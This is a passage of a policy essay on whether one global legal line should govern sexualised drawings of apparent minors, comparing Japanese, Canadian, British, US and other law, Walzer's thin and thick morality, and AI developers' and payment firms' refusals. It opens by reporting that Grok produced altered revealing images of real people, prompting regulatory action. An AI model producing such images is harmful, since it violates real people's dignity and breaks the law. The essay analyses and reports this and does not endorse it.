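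Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. On 12 January, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, began investigating whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act. India's technology ministry had already given X 72 hours to report on what it was doing about the images. California's attorney general began investigating on 14 January and told xAI two days later to stop producing illegal images. Japan's government asked X to improve its safeguards. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and in early February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris.

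X first restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothes, and that it would block the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Elon Musk, who runs both X and Grok's developer, xAI, also said that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults, with limits that vary with each country's laws. xAI was therefore willing to adjust its rules on adult images by country, although its ban on sexualising children did not vary.

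The regulators acted quickly because most of the complaints concerned altered images of real people, which many legal systems already restrict. Their response is poor evidence that they would agree about drawings of fictional characters.

### One drawing from Osaka

Suppose an artist in Osaka draws an explicit comic page about an invented, childlike character. She covers the details that Japanese publishers usually cover and uses no photograph or real model. She offers the page for sale as a digital file and a print. She has probably committed no crime under Japanese law.

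Suppose an artist in Osaka stores a drawing with a hosting company in Virginia. American law would prohibit selling it only if it were obscene, which a jury might need days to decide, but the company can decide in minutes whether it violates its terms of service. If the company deletes the page, she has no free-speech claim, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. An artist in Paris could at least demand reasons under the Digital Services Act, but that law does not protect a customer in Osaka.

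A Japanese company may host a page containing a drawing under Japanese law and its own terms. If an IWF analyst decides that the drawing breaks British law, the page's address may go on the IWF's list of non-photographic images. A network in Denmark that uses the list could block the page, although Danish law may allow its customers to look at it.

A reader in Toronto tries to buy the print with a credit card. The shop's bank may refuse to handle such sales for fear of breaking the card network's rules. The bank doesn't need to show that the drawing is illegal in either Japan or Canada.

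If the payment does go through, Canadian law applies at the border. Officers can open the parcel and seize the print. The buyer can challenge the seizure in court but may also face criminal charges. A downloaded file doesn't go through border inspection, but the buyer commits an offence by knowingly opening it. Canadian prosecutors might also try to charge the artist with distribution. Japan would be unlikely to extradite her for conduct that is lawful there, so her main risk would come from travelling to Canada.

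At home in Osaka, she later uploads an unfinished sketch of the same character, which nobody else has seen, to an American AI service and asks it to add colour. The service refuses because of its developer's rule, and the company may close her account. It could also report her to NCMEC, although the American duty to report concerns child pornography, which by definition excludes drawings. If she lived in Toronto, the private-use exception from *Sharpe* would protect the sketch while she kept it to herself, but the developer's rule has no such exception.

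## Whether one global line can be defended

With one worldwide rule, the artist in Osaka could learn a single standard instead of checking her page against Japanese law, Canadian law, a British blocking list and the terms of several American companies. Whether she should have to accept such a rule depends on what it prohibits and what happens to people who break it.

### Four candidate lines

Most governments and campaigners defend some version of one of four lines. They run from the narrowest ban to the widest, and each covers everything the narrower ones do.

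- The real-child line covers images that use or show a real child, including altered photographs.
- The realistic-image line adds photorealistic fictional images.
- The obscenity line adds drawn images that a court finds obscene.
- The depiction line covers every sexualized depiction of an apparent minor, however unrealistic it is and whatever its purpose.

A global line needs a reason that people of different religions and politics can accept without adopting somebody else's view of sex or art. It should also cover few harmless images, miss few harmful ones, and lead courts in different countries to similar results.

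The real-child line does well on nearly all of this. Harata's *Legal Regulation on Virtual Image of Child Abuse*, a Japanese conference paper, gives the usual reason for a strict ban, that the image is genuine evidence of child abuse. That reason does not quite fit an altered school photograph, because nobody recorded any abuse, but the pupil whose face appears in it still has her own grounds for complaint. A Catholic, a secular liberal and a feminist may disagree about almost everything else in sexual ethics and still agree that these children have been wronged. The line's main weakness is that it misses images of real children whom nobody can identify.

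The realistic-image line deals with that weakness. Its main justification is that police and juries cannot reliably tell a convincing synthetic picture from a photograph, which someone can accept without deciding whether fantasy is immoral. Strict defenders of free expression will still object to punishing one person so that the state can convict others more easily. Courts would also disagree about borderline images, as the 39th drawing in the Swedish case shows, but most images are clearly on one side of the line or the other.

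In *Virtual Child Pornography, Human Trafficking and Japanese Law*, Ribeiro, a law scholar who taught in Tokyo, defends this line for Japan. He would ban images that viewers cannot distinguish from pictures of a real child, but he would not ban manga. He would also make it a crime to show any sexual drawing of this kind to a minor, or to anyone who does not want to see it. On grooming, he cites a study of 561 sex offenders, 53 of whom had shown pornography to children. They had mostly used ordinary adult pornography, so a ban on drawings would not have covered most of that conduct.

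Ribeiro's proposal is weaker because he wants to prosecute these offences as human trafficking. The treaty definition he relies on involves recruiting, moving or receiving people in order to exploit them. Making a synthetic image that depicts no real person does not fit that definition, and stretching it would raise the same dispute over wording as the term "child sexual abuse material".

The obscenity line works better as a national rule than as a global one. Most societies think some sexual images are indecent, but they disagree about which. A Japanese court mainly considers how explicit a drawing is, while jurors in Arkansas may be more troubled by the apparent age of the figure. If Japan and the United States signed a treaty against "obscene" drawings, the same text would ban different drawings in each country. An international court could not solve this by applying community standards,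 because it would first have to decide which community's standards to use.

### Witting's case for a wide line

Drawing the line at depiction requires a reason that applies even to a crude cartoon. Witting argues that people learn from sexual images of children, real or fictional, to see children as sexual objects. Many present the child as a willing partner with an adult's power to consent, which denies the difference between children and adults on which child protection depends. She argues that a law permitting such images helps make it normal to see children this way.

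Witting would exempt pictures that people make and keep for themselves from a ban because, in her view, a thought influences society only when someone shares it. The ban would still cover a person who downloads somebody else's picture, because he has received its message. She would also exempt figures that only remotely resemble a human child, such as fairies.

These exceptions follow from her reason, so her proposal is more coherent than most existing bans. But normalisation is itself a factual claim, though she presents it as an alternative to "disputable facts" that scientists might test. Legal drawings might change how people see children, or most people might despise them, as they do many other lawful things. Someone who doubts the effect has no reason to accept the line, whatever their moral tradition.

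### Four difficult images

The lines are easiest to compare on images that their supporters seldom have in mind.

| Image | Real-child line | Realistic-image line | Obscenity line | Depiction line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greek cup with a sexual scene and a youthful figure | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful because of its value | Banned unless the law exempts it |
| Drawing of an adult character with a childlike body | Lawful | Lawful | Depends on the court | Depends on whether looks or stated age count |
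| Drawing of a childlike creature that is not human | Lawful | Lawful | Depends on the court | Unclear |
| Photorealistic AI image with no traceable source | Lawful unless prosecutors prove the child is real | Banned | Banned | Banned |

A museum curator would be surprised to learn that the cup is illegal, and nearly every legislature would write an exception for her. Legislators would then have to define what makes the cup different. The object's age alone is a poor criterion, since it would protect an old picture but not an identical new one. Artistic or historical value is a better criterion, but courts would have to judge it, and their judgments will vary between countries.

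A rule based on looks leaves artists uncertain about characters with childlike bodies. Some adults are very small or look young for their age, and the rule also classes a sexual drawing that resembles them as a picture of a child. The realistic-image line has the same problem when the picture is photorealistic.

Witting places the fairy on a scale from lifelike children to plainly non-human creatures, and gives artistic freedom more weight the closer an image is to the non-human end. This is sensible, but it is hard to limit the reasoning as she does. Many manga characters hardly resemble a real child either, as the Swedish Supreme Court recognised. If resemblance to real children is what matters, her scale may support a rule closer to the realistic-image line than to the depiction line.

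The real-child line works worst for untraceable AI images, because the owner benefits from the doubt whether or not the child exists. This is the main reason to prefer the realistic-image line.

### Thin and thick morality

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1985), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer observes that virtually every human society prohibits murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. He calls these prohibitions a minimal code, and says that they provide a framework for moral life "but only a framework". Each society has to work out which killings are murder and which lies count as betrayal, and societies reach different answers.

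In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer describes two kinds of moral argument. People have "thick" arguments among themselves, drawing on a shared history, literature and religion that outsiders may barely understand. When they argue with foreigners, their arguments are "thin" and limited to the smaller number of things that everyone recognises.

By the thin part, Walzer means the features that recur in many thick moralities, not a foundation on which each culture later built. *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, brings out this point. The thin part is not a complete morality, and nobody lives by it alone.

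His example is the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. In *Maximalism and The Social Critic*, a chapter of the same book, he recalls that Western readers felt instant solidarity with dissidents who opposed tyranny. Yet the earliest dissidents wanted a better kind of communism in its place, which many of their Western admirers would have rejected.

People react similarly to a video of real abuse. A Japanese publisher and a Canadian prosecutor will both be horrified by it, whatever their views on art. But they will disagree about the publisher's comics, because that judgment depends on beliefs that vary between cultures about what drawing is for, whether fantasy reveals desire, and how society should treat sex.

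### What "do not sexually exploit children" settles

Almost everyone accepts the rule "do not sexually exploit children", but applying it requires deciding what a child is and what counts as exploitation. Campaigners sometimes write as though the rule alone settled the question about drawings.

Even for real people, age limits differ between laws, as they do between New South Wales and Australian federal law. A drawn figure raises a further question, since it is not a person and is a child only within the fiction.

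The word "exploit" is no easier. In the ordinary sense, to exploit someone is to use them unfairly, so there must be an actual person who is used. Witting and some feminists use a wider sense, in which a picture exploits children as a group by presenting them as available for sex. Neither reading is absurd, but anyone who uses the rule to condemn a cartoon has already chosen the wider one, and the condemnation depends on that choice rather than on the rule alone.

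The rule still gives a clear answer in many cases, even if "child" and "exploit" are uncertain in borderline ones. Any reasonable definition of "child" includes a living six-year-old, and any reasonable definition of "exploit" includes filming her abuse.

What countries agree to prohibit also changes over time. Walzer thinks that societies reached even their most basic prohibitions slowly, through many people arguing over many years. Agreement that possessing images of real abuse should be a crime is fairly recent. Witting notes that lawyers debated in the 1980s and 1990s whether possession should be an offence, and Japan made it one only in 2014. People who want the line to cover fictional images can fairly say that agreement on those may follow.

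They might also borrow Walzer's view that moral progress consists less in finding new principles than in applying old ones to people whom society had excluded. Those people were real and could complain of their exclusion, whereas an invented character has no claim that anybody has ignored. The argument works only if the excluded group is real children, and then it again needs evidence that drawings affect them.

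### Disagreements about facts and about values

Two legislators who care only about preventing abuse might still disagree about whether drawings lead some readers to attack children or keep some from doing so. That is a factual disagreement, and a good enough study would resolve it, but nobody has yet managed to do one.

Two other people might agree that drawings have no effect on anyone's conduct but disagree about whether the law should condemn contempt for children or leave it alone when it is private. No study of offending could settle their dispute, because they already agree about the effects.

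Much of the debate mixes value judgements with factual claims. Chris Mathews, a writer whom Ribeiro discusses, argues that lawful drawings weaken the taboo against sexual interest in children, and that the taboo deters people who might otherwise act on that interest. A reader can accept the value judgement that the taboo deserves support but reject the factual claims that drawings weaken it and that weakening it leads to abuse.

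Courts also disagree about how much evidence a government needs to justify a ban. In *De Reuck*, South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld a ban that covered imaginary children. According to Witting, the judges admitted that experts were not unanimous, but thought it "common sense" that such material would sometimes encourage abuse or help with grooming. They also held that sexualised images harm the dignity of all children. Witting prefers this approach to the American one, since scientists are rarely unanimous and a demand for unanimity could block any law. However, the US Supreme Court asked in 2002 for a stronger link to abuse, not for unanimity. A country can set its standard of evidence anywhere between common sense and certainty, and its choice depends on whether it considers a wrongful conviction or a missed danger worse.

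None of this is relativism, the view that an act can be right or wrong only by the standards of a particular society, and differences between laws do not prove that view. Countries once differed on whether owning photographs of real abuse should be legal, and it is much more plausible that some of them were wrong than that such photographs were harmless in one country and harmful in the next. A person can also reject relativism and still oppose a global ban on drawings, on the grounds that the evidence is poor or that force is the wrong way to settle the matter.

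Relativism is an awkward basis for defending Japan. The rule that no society may impose its morality on another is meant to apply to all societies, but a consistent relativist cannot claim that it binds those who reject it. Walzer avoids this problem because he defends the minimal code as universal. *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics* (2018), a commentary on his work, explains that the fact that a practice would be unjust at home gives nobody a reason to interfere with it in a society where it is not unjust. But a practice that led to the abuse of Japanese children would be unjust in Japan too, so the case for tolerating Japan's comics depends partly on whether they lead to abuse, which is disputed.

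### The case for one rule

Supporters of a uniform global rule point out that images cross borders. Loo (2008), in *Japan Lack of Laws on Virtual Child Porn Criticized*, reports a speech by the psychologist Ethel Quayle at a world congress on child exploitation in Rio de Janeiro. Quayle complained that Japan's failure to restrict manga and anime let "problematic" images spread to other countries, including those that had banned them. A British ban has little effect if people in Britain can download the same comic from abroad.

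The spread of images across borders makes national laws harder to enforce but not useless, because Canada or Britain can still prosecute its own citizens for downloading them. Nor is that spread enough on its own to justify a global rule. Every country exports something that another bans, and few people think the strictest country should therefore decide for the rest.

Witting argues more practically that the double-criminality condition can block help between police forces when their laws differ, and that organised criminals look for "safe havens" with permissive laws. This argument is close to decisive for images of real children, because a server in a permissive country may hold the only clue to where a child is, and a delay of months may mean months of further abuse. With drawings, there is no child to find. A business may still move to a permissive country to sell drawings elsewhere,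 but whether that abuses the difference in laws or is ordinary trade depends on whether the drawings should be illegal.

A single rule would also give people fair warning, because what is legal at home would be legal abroad. McLelland quotes a colleague at a Japanese university where the library's open shelves hold comics like those for which an American collector went to prison. The colleague tells students going abroad to leave anything explicit at home and to check their computers.

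Yet shared rules don't guarantee the same decisions. McLelland describes a Japanese parody animation that Australian censors rated as suitable from age 15 and British censors restricted to adults. New Zealand banned it in 2004 because of the main character's apparent age. The three countries reached different decisions despite sharing a language, a legal tradition and a broadly similar attitude to such material. A worldwide rule on depictions would have to work across countries that differ much more.

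The best moral argument for a uniform rule is that children in permissive countries deserve equal protection. If sexual drawings endanger children, they do so in Osaka as much as in Toronto, and a child in Osaka should not have less protection because her country has a large comics industry. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has established that drawings endanger children, although photographs of real abuse plainly do.

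### The case against one rule

Opponents of a global ban often describe it as Western countries imposing their values on Japan. After the UN's special rapporteur criticised manga in 2015, the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, objected that "American or Western mores are not global mores". Its director, Charles Brownstein, said he had seen older and middle-aged women at a huge Tokyo comics fair selling the kind of comics the rapporteur wanted to ban. He saw their work as an imaginative game unconnected to how they would behave. According to Ribeiro, the Japanese government also complained that the rapporteur's report showed a poor understanding of Japan and its culture.

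The force of the objection is clearer when the roles are reversed. Japanese law can punish the sale of an explicit picture of two adults if the artist censors too little of it. If Japan persuaded the United Nations to make that rule universal, a lot of pornography that is legal in Canada would become criminal, and the argument that the rule protects public morals would not reassure Canadians.

But Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States all leave some drawings lawful, while South Korea's ban covers drawn characters, so the division is not between the West and Japan. Japanese people also disagree with one another. Loo's *UNICEF Japan Continues Push against Virtual Child Porn* (2008) describes a meeting of about 90 people in Tokyo, where UNICEF's Japanese branch campaigned for Japan's parliament to restrict manga, anime and games. Most respondents to this year's Child Fund Japan survey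 wanted a wide ban.

Walzer contrasts an imperial judge, who applies the principles of a distant capital to people he barely knows, with a "connected critic", who argues with fellow citizens from shared values. Japanese feminists who say that the comics lower the standing of girls are connected critics, so nobody can dismiss their argument as foreign. But their existence does not justify foreign pressure. A majority vote in Japan would not settle whether the state may imprison an artist either, since a majority can also impose its taste on a minority.

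The loss of lawful art is easier to document than the effect on children. In 2013 Japanese police arrested three editors at a magazine publisher for obscenity over previously acceptable material. The editors pleaded guilty, and Brownstein reports that commercial and amateur publishers then began to censor themselves widely. The obscenity law does not mention the age of characters, so a ban on apparent minors would add a second uncertain test, whether a character looks like a minor.

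Supporters can answer that a good statute would exempt serious art. An exemption helps a defendant in court, but it helps much less at the border or in a publisher's office, where customs officers and editors who are unsure about a work will usually reject it. Drawing the line at realistic images avoids most of this problem.

Brownstein also thinks that the dispute over manga distracts from children who are being abused now. The rapporteur had found that Japanese police were reluctant to investigate unless the child complained, that offenders received light penalties, and that victims had too little help. Newspaper editors chose to focus on what she said about manga. A country can reform its police and its comics law in the same year, but officers who have to examine drawings have less time to look for abused children. CBLDF quotes a 2014 news report in which Daisuke Okeda, a lawyer for Japanese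 animators, argued that banning animation would not serve a law whose goal is to protect real minors.

If every country adopted the same ban, it would also become much harder to discover whether the ban was a mistake, a problem the debate has mostly overlooked. Researchers learn about the effects of laws by comparing places that have them with places that do not. England and Scotland provide a weak comparison, and Japan and South Korea might provide another.

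### A prison sentence, a treaty and a refusal

People who ask for a global line may want a criminal law, a treaty obligation, or a rule that companies follow everywhere. These affect people differently, so they need different amounts of justification.

A criminal law allows the police to search a person's home and a court to send that person to prison. Someone convicted of a sexual offence can also lose their job, family and home, even if the sentence is short. A state that does this should be able to show that the person wronged or endangered somebody, and should have told them beforehand what was forbidden. The real-child line easily meets that standard. The realistic-image line can meet it if the penalties are lower where nobody was hurt. The depiction line has difficulty meeting it, especially for a drawing that its owner has shown to nobody.

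A treaty minimum leaves governments free to ban more, so it needs reasons that very different societies can share but need not express everything that any of them believes. Walzer imagines travellers from many cultures who have to agree on rules for a place where they are all staying. He compares these rules to a hotel room, which is decent and useful but no model for everyone's home, and sees no reason why the travellers should have to live by them after they return.

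The image suits the internet quite well. States could agree on what nobody may send through the shared space and still disagree about what an adult in Japan may read. Walzer thinks organisations such as Amnesty International do useful work when they press for a moral minimum, provided they do not try to enforce a complete morality. By that standard, a treaty can reasonably require every state to adopt the real-child line and encourage them to adopt the realistic-image line. A treaty that required the depiction line would impose one side's answer to a question of thick morality.

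A company's refusal to make a picture does much less to the person who asked than a criminal conviction would. Suppose 1,000 people request a sexual drawing of an apparent minor, and 30 of them have a good reason, such as a woman finishing a comic about her own abuse. A law that convicted all 1,000 would make criminals of 30 people who had done nothing wrong. If a company refused all 1,000, those 30 would lose some time and perhaps some money, because they would have to draw the picture by hand or hire an illustrator.

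The company also has no reliable way to find the 30. Anyone can claim to be a survivor, and the service cannot hear witnesses or examine the rest of the book. A court with this little information has reason to acquit, but a service deciding whether to make something has reason to hold back, because a mistaken refusal does little harm, while a mistaken acceptance creates a new image.

Allowing an act is also different from taking part in it. A printer may believe that a book should be legal and still decline to print it, and nobody would expect him to prove that the book causes crime. Similarly, an AI developer whose system draws the picture may refuse because the evidence is uncertain, because its staff find the work repugnant, or because it does not want its name on the result. Those reasons would not justify a legislature in jailing anyone. A broad refusal to produce such images, including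 drawings, can therefore be reasonable even if no country should imprison people for making them.

The same tolerance does not extend to everything a company might do. Closing an account may destroy years of unrelated work, and reporting a customer to the authorities may start a criminal investigation. The more an action resembles a punishment, the better the company's evidence should be and the more the customer needs a chance to reply. A good reason for refusing to draw a picture also does not justify refusing to explain the law on such pictures or to discuss the history of manga.

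### When a few companies decide for everyone

The printer's freedom to refuse is easy to accept because there are other printers. If a handful of companies supply most of a service and all adopt the same rule, a customer who disagrees has few alternatives. The rule then works rather like a law, but without parliamentary debate or a right of appeal to a court. A Japanese voter can try to change Japan's statute but has no vote on a California developer's policy, even if that policy determines what she can make with the tools most artists use.

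This objection is about who decides, so it remains even if the rule is a good one. How serious it is depends on what people can do without the company. An artist whom every AI service refuses can still draw by hand. She is at a disadvantage compared with artists who use AI to draw harmless subjects, but nobody has stopped her from speaking.

A shop that loses its card payments has no simple alternative. Refusals in finance also spread well beyond the material that first prompted concern. In *Japan Financial Services Agency reportedly says selling adult games alone shouldn’t be grounds for debanking*, Amber V (2026) describes a meeting that October between Japan's financial regulator, the politician Zenko Kurishita and affected creators. The regulator reportedly said that selling adult games should not by itself be a reason for refusing financial services, but did not think the problem was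 common enough to require action.

A month later, Amber V reported that a Japanese platform where fans support artists had dropped part of its Mastercard service, which affected payments to creators of adult work. For the previous two months, creators had complained that the platform was suspending their work or asking them to change it. These disputes were about adult content in general, not specifically drawings of apparent minors. An artist who draws only adult characters can therefore lose income under rules that are most persuasively justified as protecting children.

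Forcing an AI developer to draw what it finds repugnant would be a poor remedy, because its refusal does little harm and the order would make it take part. Governments could instead ask developers with a large share of the market to publish their rules in plain terms, say whether the rules cover cartoons, and have a person check the decision when a customer loses an account. There is a case for going further with payment companies. They do not make the comics, and hardly anyone thinks that a bank endorses every book its customers buy. A country that has decided a drawing is lawful could reasonably require them to process the sale, much as it requires an electricity company to supply the shop.
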